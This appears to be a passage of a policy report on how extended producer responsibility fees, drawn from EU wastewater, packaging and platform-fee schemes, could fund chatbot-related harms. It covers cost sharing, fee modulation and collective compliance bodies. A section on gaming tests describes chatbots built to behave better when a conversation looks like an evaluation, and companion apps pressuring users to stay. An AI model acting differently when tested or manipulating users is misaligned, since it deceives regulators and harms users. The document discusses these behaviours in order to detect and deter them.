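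The dispute is mainly about why only the pharmaceutical and cosmetics industries should pay. The European Commission's impact assessment attributed about 92% of the micropollutants in urban wastewater to them, according to Bluefield Research's *EU Provisions to Reshape Wastewater Strategies for Pharma and Cosmetics* (2026). Cosmetics accounted for 26%. Cosmetics Europe's *Advocate General rejects targeting of pharmaceuticals and cosmetics sectors as sole funders* (2026) puts that figure at 1% to 2%. The association objects that the Commission counted banned substances, an insecticide that cosmetics do not contain, and common dietary fats.

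Cosmetics Europe represents companies that would have to pay, but its objection shows how much their bill depends on the estimate of their industry's contribution. On the Commission's figures, cosmetics companies would owe about €28 million of every €100 million that the two industries pay. If cosmetics contributed 2% and medicines still contributed 66%, the cosmetics companies would owe about €3 million.

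Poland asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the charge in March 2025. It argues that the law ignores other polluters, treats companies unequally and imposes disproportionate costs (EUR-Lex, *Case C-193/25*, 2025). Companies and trade associations also brought cases. The General Court (2026), one level below the Court of Justice, rejected Cosmetics Europe's challenge in February because the law did not concern the association individually. It dismissed sixteen such cases in all, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?*. In May, an Irish court asked the Court of Justice whether the charge was valid.

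Some drug companies have appealed against the dismissals. *ECJ Proceedings* (2026), a statement by their lawyers at Clifford Chance, argues that the division of costs is "not linked to actual causation" and could make some essential medicines unprofitable.

On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to annul the charge. She questioned the science and the method behind the choice of the two industries, according to Europa Press' *Abogada General del TJUE, contraria a que farmacéuticas financien el 80%* (2026). EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, reports that she found serious flaws in the toxicity calculation and no scientifically sound comparison of all relevant sources. It opposes the charge but supports cleaner water and says its members will pay a fair share.

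BDEW, a German association whose members include water companies, points out that Kokott also raised the possibility of reopening the hearing. BDEW wants the court to re-examine the studies and data. It also argues that making the public and other businesses pay the whole cost would break the polluter-pays principle. BDEW too has an interest in the outcome, because its members need someone to fund the new treatment.

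Kokott's opinion does not bind the court. The Commission still calls its economic assessment "robust" and expects a judgment in 2027, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa activa salvaguardas a medicamentos ante la Directiva de Aguas* (2026). EU countries must write the directive into national law by 31 July 2027, so some may have to set up the charge before they know whether it is lawful.

A chatbot charge could face the same objection. If a legislature blamed chatbots for loneliness without examining social networks, video apps and games, chatbot developers could argue that it had singled them out. An accurate split among A, B and C would not resolve that objection. The legislature would need to compare the main causes of loneliness before choosing who pays, and to publish the comparison.

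### When rough shares are fair enough

No EPR scheme divides costs exactly. Britain charges producers for each packaging material by weight, although two bottles of equal weight may cost different amounts to collect. Producers can accept some error because councils do pay to handle packaging waste, and because each producer's payment partly reflects the cost of handling its packaging.

A rough split is easier to defend when the amounts are small and the money funds a shared service. If A, B and C have 50 million users between them, the €30 million bill averages 60 cents a user. Dividing it by use would overcharge B by €3 million, or 20 cents for each of its 15 million users. That might be tolerable for a year or two while researchers measured harm rates, but it would be much harder to justify if the bill were ten times as large.

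Rough shares are unfair if the errors always favour the same kind of company. A charge based on hours of use would regularly undercharge small, harmful products such as C. The regulator could instead give each type of chatbot a provisional harm rate and let any company replace it with the result of an independent test. The *Sindell* ruling similarly made companies pay damages in proportion to their market share unless they could prove they had not made the product that caused the injury. Putting the burden of proof on chatbot companies is reasonable because they hold most of the data, but the regulator should pay for small companies' tests.

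Dividing the harm among producers makes sense only if chatbots caused it. A cautious regulator could charge only for the lowest amount that the evidence supports. In the example, a relative risk between 1.0 and 1.4 would justify no charge for care, because the cost due to chatbots could be zero. If larger trials narrowed the range to between 1.1 and 1.3, that cost would lie between €16 million and €43 million, and the regulator could start by dividing €16 million.

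## Setting the fee and varying it by design

Once a regulator has estimated how much harm each producer's chatbots cause, it can use that estimate to set a fee. It has to choose a unit to charge for, such as users or hours of use, and decide how much less a company should pay for a safer chatbot.

### Covering costs or charging for harm

A fee can recover the cost of a service, or it can equal marginal harm, the harm that one more unit of use causes. The economist Arthur Pigou argued for the second kind of fee in 1920. A company that pays for all the harm it causes saves money by changing its product whenever the change costs less than the harm it prevents.

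A fee that recovers the cost of treatment can differ widely from one that matches the marginal harm. Suppose a clinic for people dependent on chatbots costs €8 million a year to keep open, plus €1,000 for each patient. With 2,000 patients it costs €10 million, so recovering the cost would take a fee of €5,000 a patient. One more patient adds only €1,000 to the clinic's bill, but if dependence also costs that patient €6,000 in lost earnings, the marginal harm is €7,000 and the fee is too low.

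Waste schemes charge fees to recover their costs. In a typical collective scheme, the fee represents the average cost of treating a given kind of waste (Joltreau, 2018).

### The European cost ceiling

Article 8a(4) of the EU's Waste Framework Directive sets both a minimum and a maximum for producers' payments. The payments must cover the collection, transport and treatment of the waste, minus income from reused products, recovered materials and unclaimed deposits. They must also cover public information and data reporting. Countries can let producers pay less than the full cost if a scheme would not otherwise be viable, but producers must usually still pay at least 80% of it.

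Under point (c) of the article, payments must not exceed what is necessary to provide waste services "in a cost-efficient way". This ceiling applies to schemes under the EU's older directives on vehicles, batteries and electronics, but the minimum does not.

Under the same article, collective schemes must vary their fees by product design where possible, for example according to how durable or repairable a product is. The ceiling applies to a scheme as a whole rather than to each producer, as Erdmann and Walkowitz (2025) explain in *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives*. A PRO can therefore charge one producer more than its waste costs to manage and another less. But if the scheme only just covers its costs, any discount for one producer has to be funded by higher fees for others.

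A chatbot law would fall outside the directive, so a legislature could choose its own ceiling on the fee. Copying the European ceiling would let companies check their bills against real accounts and would stop the government from using the fee as general revenue. However, the fee would then exclude any harm that no service repairs.

With the ceiling in place, the regulator could still charge producers A, B and C according to the harm they cause. The €30 million in that example is money the country spends on care, and a ceiling limits the total, not how the regulator divides it.

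### Users, hours, tokens or revenue

Suppose a companion app and a programming assistant each have a million users. The companion's users talk to it for an hour a day and pay €5 a month. The programmers spend 20 minutes a day giving their assistant instructions and pay €20 a month. The assistant then works alone for hours and processes 99 times as many tokens (pieces of words) as the companion. The two companies' shares of a bill would depend almost entirely on whether it was divided by number of users, users' time, revenue or tokens.

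| Unit | Companion app | Programming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50% | 50% |
| Hours of conversation | 75% | 25% |
| Tokens | 1% | 99% |
| Revenue | 20% | 80% |

If the fee pays for treating dependence, dividing it among companies by hours of use makes the most sense. Dividing it by tokens would put nearly the whole cost on a programming tool, although companies that rent out models already bill by token. Revenue appears in audited accounts and reflects what a company can afford, but a free companion app would owe nothing. If the fee were based on the number of users, a company would owe the same for someone who asks for one recipe a month as for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

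Basing the fee on hours of use has faults too. A company might count only the seconds when a user is typing, so the law would have to define when a session starts and ends. Some hours of use are also more harmful than others.

The number of factual answers is a better unit for false information, because a wrong answer can do the same damage in a short conversation as in a long one. Revenue is an adequate unit for a levy that is not meant to track harm, such as one that pays the regulator's staff or subsidises minority languages.

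### Europe's fee on large platforms

The EU already charges large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) requires the European Commission to estimate its costs for the following year and divide them among the services according to their average monthly users in the EU.

No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million and one that makes a loss pays nothing. The other providers cover the difference. If one of three equally large platforms made a loss, each of the other two would pay 50% more. Social Media Today objects that a platform can pay nothing even if it has the most users. A similar cap for chatbots could exempt a developer that spent all its income on new data centres.

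*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that the European Commission charged providers €54.8 million in fees in 2025 to cover its work in 2026, and that every provider paid on time. In 2025 the Commission spent €42.6 million of a forecast €58.2 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

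Counting users has proved harder than collecting the fee. Providers counted users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept confidential, so the Commission relied on estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' reported figures or asked them for more information.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could apply the same method to every service. The fee divides a fixed total, so each service's share depends on its size relative to the others. But the court annulled the 2023 fee decision because the Commission had set out the method only in an annex to its decisions. It should have used a delegated act, a type of regulation that national experts discuss and that the European Parliament and governments can block.

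Meta won a parallel case over Facebook and Instagram. The companies still had to pay, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The court kept the fee decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when the Commission listed eleven pending cases about the fee. In the newer cases, companies dispute how the Commission counts users and its use of a whole corporate group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). A chatbot law could avoid some of this litigation by defining users or hours in its own text.

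ChatGPT will soon be among the services that pay. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of its European users. A fee based on that number would not count people who use ChatGPT only for company.

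Like any flat fee, the supervisory fee gives platforms no reason to become safer.

### Bonuses, penalties and finer categories

Fee modulation means raising or lowering a producer's fee according to the design of its product. A bonus reduces the basic fee for a product that meets a standard, and a penalty increases it for a product that fails. A scheme can also divide products into finer categories and charge a different rate for each, for example by type of plastic.

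Erdmann and Walkowitz report that many countries vary their fees by only 5% to 30%. But in France, since laws passed in 2020 and 2021, bonuses can cancel a fee completely and penalties can exceed it, according to *Everything you need to know about EPR fee modulation*, a guide by the French environment agency, ADEME.

Britain is introducing fee modulation for packaging in stages. Under PackUK's (2025) policy, companies rate their packaging red, amber or green for recyclability. Producers pay the basic rate for amber packaging. For red packaging, they pay 1.2 times that rate in 2026–27, 1.6 times in 2027–28 and twice the rate in 2028–29. The extra money funds a discount on green packaging, so the total that producers pay does not change.

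PackUK illustrates the calculation with 6,000 tonnes of plastic, paper and glass and a red rate of twice the basic one. Producers pay an extra £178,300 for red packaging, and this money funds the discount on green packaging. Green fees would total £853,000 at the basic rate, so the discount is 178,300 ÷ 853,000, or 20.9%. The fee for a tonne of rigid plastic, £423 at the basic rate, would then be £846 if the plastic is rated red and about £335 if green.

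The first year's fee differences are much smaller. Resource Media's *Modulated EPR fees set* gives illustrative rates for 2026–27, in which the gap between red and green plastic is £130 a tonne. That is less than 0.4p for a 28-gram bottle. The criteria still affect many products, since 45% of the plastic packaging on the British market failed them.

### What modulation has achieved in France

France has more experience of modulating fees than most countries, but its early modulated fees had little direct effect on design. *Eco-modulation as a driver for eco-design* (Micheaux and Aggeri, 2021) concluded that modulation needs intense discussion with those affected, collective monitoring and support from other policies.

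Plastics Engineering's *What is Ecomodulation* (2024) attributes the weak effect of fee modulation to the small sums involved. The fee adjustment for a mobile phone designed without regard for the environment was about €0.02, so producers preferred to pay it. The article is more positive about packaging, for which a 50% discount on the fee could be worth about 1.6% of the product's price. It says that modulation has improved packaging design but does not show how much of the improvement the fees caused.

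Campaigners doubt that the stronger rules will be enough. GAIA thought it too early to judge the 2020 law fully, but expected many of the schemes' faults to remain. Alice Elfassi of Zero Waste France told Resource Recycling that the packaging scheme had not increased reuse, and that the budget for new reuse targets was too small for large projects.

*Restoring the incentives for eco-design in extended producer responsibility* (Lifset, Kalimo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wider literature and also found that fees were often too low. The criteria had only weak links to environmental results, and rules differed between countries. It recommends treating modulation as an experiment for now.

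### An experiment with 377 professionals

Erdmann and Walkowitz ran a laboratory-style experiment with 377 industry professionals who had management experience, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each participant played a manager choosing a company's main product, which could have one of three levels of environmental design and weigh one, two or three kilograms.

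With no fee, the manager made €12 from the worst design, €10 from the middle one and €8 from the best. The researchers paid participants according to their profits. They also bought carbon certificates and withdrew them from the market, spending €2 for the worst design and €6 for the best, so the choices had a real environmental effect.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five fee systems. Design levels in the table run from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

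| System | Fee | Profit from worst, middle and best design | Average design level | Average fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | None | €12, €10, €8 | 2.05 | None |
| Weight | €1, €3 or €5 for 1, 2 or 3 kg | €12, €10, €8, minus the fee | 2.01 | €2.41 |
| Bonus | €4, reduced to €1 for the best design | €8, €6, €7 | 2.72 | €1.57 |
| Penalty | €1, raised to €4 for the other designs | €8, €6, €7 | 2.65 | €1.70 |
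| Finer categories | €5, €3 or €1 from worst to best | €7, €7, €7 | 2.60 | €1.79 |

All three forms of modulation led to much better designs than no fee did. The effect was 0.96 standard deviations for the bonus and 0.85 for the penalty, both large by the usual conventions. Participants' designs saved 32% more carbon with the bonus, 29% more with the penalty and 27% more with finer categories. The differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

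The weight-based fee reduced the average weight from 1.97 to 1.66 kilograms but did not improve environmental design. Managers responded to what the fee was based on, which is consistent with the history of lighter bottles.

The researchers had expected the penalty to work better than the bonus, because people usually dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, but it didn't work better. They suggest a bonus for its simplicity, although the results give no firm reason to prefer it.

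Even with the bonus, the worst design earned €1 more than the best. The average of 2.72 means that at least 72% of participants in that group chose the best design, so many of them gave up money for the environment. The fee had reduced the cost of choosing the best design from €4 to €1. A manager who answers to shareholders may be less willing to give up that money.

The fees may also have weakened some people's own motives. Without a fee, participants who cared more about nature chose better designs. With finer fee categories, that relationship disappeared, perhaps because people felt that the fee had already paid for the damage. Designs still improved on average.

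The experiment is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but real companies would probably respond less. The fees averaged €3, or 30% of the average profit without a fee, whereas many real fees are tiny. Participants picked a finished design from a menu, while a company has to work out how to improve its product. Everyone also knew each design's true rating, so nobody could cheat on a test.

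### How a sugar levy changed recipes

The UK's soft drinks levy shows that a tiered fee can change products. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers originally paid 24p a litre for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p for those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing for those with less.

More than half of manufacturers had cut sugar before the levy began, according to the Treasury. The maker of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 grams per 100 millilitres to 4.7, which saved about 8p in levy on a 330-millilitre can. Coca-Cola kept its original recipe and paid the levy.

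Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020, *PLOS Medicine*) found that the proportion of drinks in British supermarkets above the 5-gram threshold had fallen by about 34 percentage points by February 2019. These recipe changes did not guarantee equal health benefits for everyone. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023, *PLOS Medicine*) estimated that the levy was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in obesity among girls aged 10 and 11, but found no clear change among boys.

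Drinks companies had good reason to respond to the levy. It added 8p to a can that sells for less than a pound, which is a substantial amount. The companies also had two years' notice and could already buy sweeteners, and laboratories can measure sugar exactly. Chatbot companies could have similar notice and face a similarly large fee, but no single feature of a chatbot predicts harm as directly as sugar does.

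### What C would gain from a redesign

Suppose producers A, B and C together supply 3 billion hours of chatbot use a year and cause €30 million of harm. A flat fee of one cent an hour would raise enough to cover it. C supplies a tenth of the hours, so it would pay €3 million, although it causes €12 million of the harm.

C could reduce its harm rate from 6 to 1, the same as its competitors'. This would cost €5 million a year, perhaps for staff to help users in a crisis, and would not change how long people used the chatbot. C's harm would fall to €2 million and the total to €20 million. Society would gain, because €5 million would prevent €10 million of harm.

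| Fee system | C pays before | C pays after | C's saving | Saving minus cost of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | €3 million | €2 million | €1 million | −€4 million |
| C's fee doubled before redesign | €6 million | €2 million | €4 million | −€1 million |
| Fee follows harm | €12 million | €2 million | €10 million | €5 million |

Under the flat fee, C's improvement lowers everyone's rate to two-thirds of a cent an hour, because there is less harm to pay for. A and B save €9 million between them without doing anything. Doubling the fee for C's old design gives C a much stronger incentive to change it, but only a fee that varies with harm saves C enough to cover the cost of the redesign. Britain's penalty for red packaging will reach the doubled rate in 2028–29.

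If the redesign were instead a single expense of €5 million, C would recover the money in 15 months with the doubled fee and in five years with the flat fee. Few developers would plan on a five-year recovery, since they may replace the model several times in that time.

Reid Lifset of Yale University, a co-author of the 2023 review, warns against making fees too precise. In an interview by Heffernan (2023), *Using eco-modulation to revive eco-design*, he said that if an environmental assessment finds a benefit five times as large, the fee should not also be five times as large, because such assessments are not accurate enough. C could make the same objection to paying six times as much per hour as its competitors.

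But a rough estimate may be enough to justify the redesign. If C had a harm rate of only 3, it would owe €7.5 million of the €30 million before the redesign and €2.5 million afterwards. The saving of €5 million would just cover the cost.

A small country acting alone could not offer C such a large saving. If five countries each offered €1.2 million for passing the same test, C would save €6 million and could pay for the redesign. If each country wrote a different test, C might have to build five versions.

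### Which behaviour should set the fee

A property of a chatbot is suitable for setting the fee if the company controls it, an independent tester can measure it, and there is reason to think that changing it would reduce harm.

How a companion responds to a goodbye is a good basis for varying the fee. De Freitas and colleagues' tests showed that companies can avoid pressuring users to stay, and users lose little without the pressure. A regulator could therefore reasonably charge companies for the tactic before anyone has proved that it causes lasting dependence.

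Responses to simulated emergencies are an even better basis for varying the fee, because a bad response could kill someone. For false information, the regulator could use guessing rates together with net scores, so that a producer could not get a low fee by making its chatbot refuse to answer.

Flattery is harder to score. A tester could describe disputes to the chatbot in which most people think the user is wrong, and count how often it takes the user's side. A panel would have to judge the disputes first, and panels in different countries might disagree. The regulator could begin with clear cases, such as a user who has lied to a friend to get money.

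Warmth and variety are poor bases for a fee, because moderate warmth can produce the most attachment and muddled answers can count as varied.

The regulator should base the fee on behaviour rather than on whether a safety feature is present. Inspectors can easily check that an app reminds users to take breaks, but a company could satisfy them with a pop-up that everyone dismisses.

A sliding scale would encourage more improvement than a single pass mark. If companies received a bonus for handling 80% of emergencies correctly, one that scored 78% would try to gain two points, but one that scored 22% might give up. A company that scored 95% would gain nothing by doing better. The soft drinks levy has a similar weakness, since the charge is the same for a drink with 4.9 grams of sugar as for one with 4.7. In November 2025 the government announced that it would lower the threshold to 4.5 grams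 from 2028.

### How companies could game the tests

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A chatbot company could likewise make its chatbot behave better whenever a conversation looked like a test. It could also train the chatbot on the test questions.

The regulator could make this harder by keeping most of its test conversations secret, replacing them regularly and sending them through ordinary accounts. It could then compare the results with real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A large difference would be a reason to investigate.

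A company might also submit a safe version of its chatbot for testing while most people use another. Suppose C offers a safe mode with a harm rate of 1, but its users spend 60% of their time in the old mode, which has a rate of 6. The average rate is 4, so C should pay €8 million. If the regulator tested only the safe mode, C would pay €2 million. The regulator needs to test every mode and weight the results by hours of use.

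The penalty for cheating has to be larger when the chance of being caught is lower. If C saves €6 million by cheating and auditors detect it a quarter of the time, the repayment and fine together must exceed €24 million to make cheating unprofitable.

A company could game the tests without breaking any rule. Its app could stop making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, for example, but send them a notification an hour later saying that it misses them. The app's test score would improve, but its users might remain just as dependent. The regulator should regularly survey users about whether they find it hard to cut down, and change the tests if scores improve but just as many users report difficulty.

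British packaging rules have moved towards testing what happens in practice. According to Circular Online's *What RAM 2027 means for packaging producers and pEPR fees*, packaging earns a green rating under the 2027 recyclability test only if councils collect it, it can be sorted and reprocessed, and there is enough working capacity to handle the amount on the market.

Even a test conducted honestly can give a misleading score by chance. If a chatbot fails 20 of 100 simulated emergencies, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. With 10,000 conversations, the range would narrow to 20% plus or minus about one percentage point. Automation could make that many tests affordable, but people would have to check a sample of the results.

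### When better design shrinks revenue

A fee may raise less money each year if it succeeds in changing what companies do. The soft drinks levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million the government had originally forecast, largely because companies had changed their recipes. A government that relies on such a fee for unrelated spending has a financial reason not to want companies to improve.

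In the laboratory experiment, the bonus raised 35% less than the weight-based fee but roughly covered waste costs, bringing in €1.57 per participant against costs of about €1.56. The weight-based fee fell short, bringing in €2.41 against costs of about €2.98, because managers could reduce the fee they owed without making waste cheaper to handle. Erdmann and Walkowitz report a larger shortfall, €1.92 of costs for every euro of revenue, because they averaged the ratios for individual participants.

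Less revenue is a problem if the costs remain. Britain's packaging scheme had a shortfall in its first year, mainly because companies corrected their figures and reported fewer tonnes, according to PackUK's *Year 1 Extended Producer Responsibility for packaging fees update*. Councils still had to collect the waste. PackUK decided not to raise that year's rates.

Using penalties to pay for bonuses protects the total raised, but the bonuses shrink as designs improve. If half of the red packaging in PackUK's example became green, the penalties would raise £89,150 instead of £178,300, and that money would be spread over more green packaging. The green discount would fall from 20.9% to about 9.5%. A company that had redesigned its packaging to earn the larger discount might feel cheated, although it would still pay less than half the red rate.

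A chatbot scheme could instead charge a two-part fee. One part would be based on hours of use and pay for fixed costs, such as testing and keeping clinics open. The other would be based on harm and pay for costs that fall as chatbots become safer, such as treating patients.

Suppose €12 million of the €30 million is fixed and €18 million depends on harm. C's redesign would reduce the total to €24 million, which the two-part fee would cover. C's bill would fall by €6 million, from €8.4 million to €2.4 million, and that saving would still be enough to pay for the redesign. If less than half of the original €30 million depended on harm, C would save less than €5 million and would have no financial reason to make the change.

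## Running a collective compliance organisation

The law usually lets a producer run its own recycling programme, but few do because it costs too much, according to *Implementing a Circular Economy with Producer Responsibility Organisations* (Joltreau and Fleckinger, 2020). If twenty drinks companies each collected their own bottles, for example, they would send twenty lorries down the same street. Most producers join a producer responsibility organisation (PRO) instead.

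Chatbot companies would have similar reasons to act together. A clinic can't sensibly treat only the users of one companion app, especially if its patients have used several.

### Six months in Oregon

Food, retail and consumer goods companies founded the Circular Action Alliance, a non-profit producer responsibility organisation (PRO), in 2022. Seven American states have passed packaging EPR laws, and the Alliance is the PRO in nearly all of them, according to *Unlocking the power of source reduction in US EPR* (Wasserman and Shanks, 2026). Its Oregon scheme was the first to start, on 1 July 2025.

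Circular Action Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* describes the work of running a collective compliance organisation. The Alliance registered 2,909 producers, which reported supplying 409,510 tons of packaging and paper in 2024. It drew up a budget, divided the costs among 60 categories of material and published a rate for each. It then sent invoices and began buying services. It ordered 12 trucks and 42,297 containers, paid sorting plants $19.2 million and opened 20 collection centres.

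The Alliance must also report to Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality, which approves its plans. In March 2026 the department accepted an earlier annual report on condition of three changes, according to a letter from the Circular Action Alliance (2026).

Producers paid $167.9 million in fees in 2025, about three times the $56.5 million the scheme spent, which included $9.7 million of start-up costs from earlier years. The Alliance says that it budgeted for high costs because so much was uncertain, and that many local governments had not finished applying for funds. It spent $233,077 of the $12.1 million it had set aside to expand local collection. The surplus could reduce fees in 2026 and 2027.

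A chatbot body could make the same mistake by charging for clinics that do not yet exist. It could avoid this by invoicing every quarter based on contracts it has already signed.

### One body, several bodies or the state

Oregon allows competing PROs if each one's members supply at least 10% of the market. The Alliance is still the only one, so producers that dislike its prices have no other PRO to join.

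Germany ended its packaging monopoly in 2003 and now has about ten competing PROs. Joltreau and Fleckinger note that fees have fallen since then. In 2012 Germany's competition authority reported that the system's annual cost had dropped from about €2 billion to less than €1 billion.

However, competition also gave the German PROs a way to cheat. They shared the cost of collection according to the tonnage each reported, so a PRO could lower its bill by reporting less. Many did this by claiming an exemption for packaging that shops supposedly took back. By 2014 so much packaging was going unreported that the system nearly collapsed, and the government abolished the exemption.

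In 2019 Germany opened a public register where anyone can check whether a company has signed up. About 60,000 companies were paying before then, and roughly 200,000 had registered within a few years. Many of the newcomers were probably small, so the tonnage covered would have grown much less. The increase is still some of the better evidence that a simple safeguard can reduce free riding.

PackUK, a public administrator, runs Britain's producer responsibility scheme for packaging. Companies had until 1 September 2026 to correct their 2025 packaging data before PackUK finalised their bills, according to letsrecycle.com's *PackUK sets deadline for 2025 packaging data resubmissions*.

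A public administrator has no members to please, but industries can still lobby ministers. In November 2026 the government exempted glass drinks containers sold directly to licensed venues (Packaging Europe, *Glass bottles sold directly to hospitality venues exempted from UK’s EPR fees*, 2026). The exemption supports the glass industry and stops businesses paying twice to recycle the same bottle, but councils' costs for household glass stay the same. If the exempt bottles were a fifth of the tonnage, the rate on the remaining glass would have to rise from £192 a tonne to £240, unless the government covered the difference.

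Research does not clearly favour either a single PRO or competing PROs. In *Screening the efficiency of packaging waste in Europe*, Croci, Colelli and colleagues compared schemes in 25 EU countries. They found that packaging recycling rates were 8 percentage points higher in countries with a single PRO than in those with competing PROs, after adjusting for other differences. But Italy's national PRO promoted the study, with support from an alliance of PROs, and the countries may also differ in ways that the adjustment missed.

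In Joltreau and Fleckinger's mathematical model, a monopoly PRO that seeks profit distorts its fees to earn more, and an independent non-profit may distort them to increase its budget. A PRO under producers' full control charges exactly what recycling costs, and competition also pushes fees down toward that cost. Even then, producers use too much material, because the fee leaves out the environmental damage.

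### How pooling weakens incentives

When members divide a bill by market share, a company that reduces the total keeps only its own share of the saving. A companion app with 2% of the market could spend €100,000 on a change that saves the clinics €1 million, but its own bill would fall by only €20,000. A company with 60% of the market would save €600,000 from the same reduction. Pooling therefore weakens small companies' incentives the most, even if their products are the most harmful.

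Annual reporting weakens the incentive further by delaying the reward. From 2026, Oregon's producers report by the end of May what they supplied in the previous year, and those reports determine the following year's fees. A producer that redesigned a bottle in January 2026 would report the change in 2027 and not pay a lower fee until 2028. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years, so a chatbot fee on that timetable might reward a company for improving a model it had already withdrawn.

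Discounts for better design have made little difference in Oregon so far. One producer qualified in 2025, by publishing assessments of its packaging's environmental impact rather than by reducing that impact. The scheme had been running for only six months, so it is too early to judge what the discounts will eventually achieve.

Pooling helps with research that benefits everyone. A company with a tenth of the market has little reason to pay alone for a better test of user dependence, because its competitors would get most of the benefit. Under a two-part fee, companies would share the cost of research but pay separately for the harm their own products cause.

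### Industry control and free riders

The Alliance's national board has 24 voting directors, each representing a founding company, so most of the 2,909 producers in the Oregon scheme have no director of their own. The founders could favour their own materials when setting fees, although there is no sign in the Oregon report that they have.

Washington and Minnesota also let the PRO propose its own target for reducing packaging, whereas California's law requires a 25% cut in single-use plastic packaging and food service ware by 2032, as Wasserman and Shanks explain.

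Even a target written into law depends on producers' data. *SB 54 plastic tonnage baseline expected to rise, CalRecycle says* (Rachal, 2026) reports that California measures its cut in plastic against what producers supplied in 2023, and expects to raise that baseline in November 2027 once more producers have submitted usable figures. If the target were a 25% cut and the baseline rose from 1 million tonnes to 1.1 million, producers would have to cut 275,000 tonnes instead of 250,000, but they could still supply 825,000 tonnes instead of 750,000. A chatbot regulator should therefore audit the starting figures before it sets a percentage target.

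Regulators can limit industry control by approving plans and ordering changes. In 2025, 96% of the material in Oregon's scheme went to buyers that had vouched for their own standards. The Alliance asked to change the timing and scope of independent checks, and in May 2026 the department agreed but ordered changes. California's approval process gives the PRO more leeway. Packaging World's *CAA Proposes 2027 California EPR Fees as CEO Fielkow Steps Down* (2026) notes that the Alliance's plan there would count as approved even if the state attached conditions. That keeps services running but makes the threat of refusal less credible.

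The Alliance cannot punish free riders itself. When a producer fails to report or pay, the Alliance writes to it and gives it three months to comply. If the producer still does not comply, the Alliance refers the case to the department, which can issue orders and fines. The Alliance also publishes a list of producers that have not complied.

In January 2026, Oregon senators asked how anyone was checking that all the required producers had registered, according to Circular Action Alliance's *Follow-up Questions from the Senate Committee on Energy and the Environment* (2026). The question cannot be answered from the membership figure alone, because it does not show how many companies should have joined. Referrals to the department began only in 2026, so it is too early to judge whether they work.

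A wholesalers' trade association challenged the Oregon law in federal court and lost in August 2026 (Pyzyk, 2026, *Oregon EPR law doesn’t violate Constitution, judge rules*). The decision allows the state to enforce the law against all covered producers, while challenges in California and Colorado continue (Nutter, 2026, *Environment & Energy Insights (September 2026)*).

### What existing industry bodies cannot do

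Technology companies already cooperate through voluntary organisations. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that one company can recognise a file that another has found. Each company decides for itself whether to remove the file.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and develop safety practices, mainly for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

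Both organisations could help a chatbot scheme with technical standards, but neither can inspect a company's records, charge it for harm or make it join. Neither needs a government licence, so no regulator can replace them or order changes to their plans.

Google has proposed a stronger body for the most advanced AI models. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, discussed the plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in July 2026 (Frazier and Walker, 2026). The industry would run the body under a federal agency's supervision, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

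Google's AI governance plan leaves widely used, less capable systems to existing laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that this lets Google help decide which harms lawmakers treat as special. Dependence on a companion app would probably fall outside the new body's remit.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

Companies can also influence a scheme before it exists by shaping the law that defines its members. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a new Oregon law but added provisions that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could spare Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits by users, and the strictest limits let only the state's attorney general enforce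 the law.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. It did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

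This evidence shows that Google tried to influence the bills, but not that it wrote them. States often copy each other's laws, and campaigners also draft bills, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center did for chatbots. However, The Markup's *Google wasn’t against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that Google had previously organised opposition to a California privacy bill on which it had taken no official position. The company had registered to lobby on 17 bills that year but publicly stated its view on only one.

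Exemptions have become common. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 state companion bot laws demand of AI providers* found that all 12 laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business or other narrow uses. Many of these exemptions are reasonable, since a chatbot that tracks parcels is unlikely to make anyone dependent. But each exemption from a collective scheme leaves the remaining companies to cover more of the scheme's fixed costs. A legislature should publish any exemption wording that companies or campaigners propose, along with an estimate of which products it would exempt.

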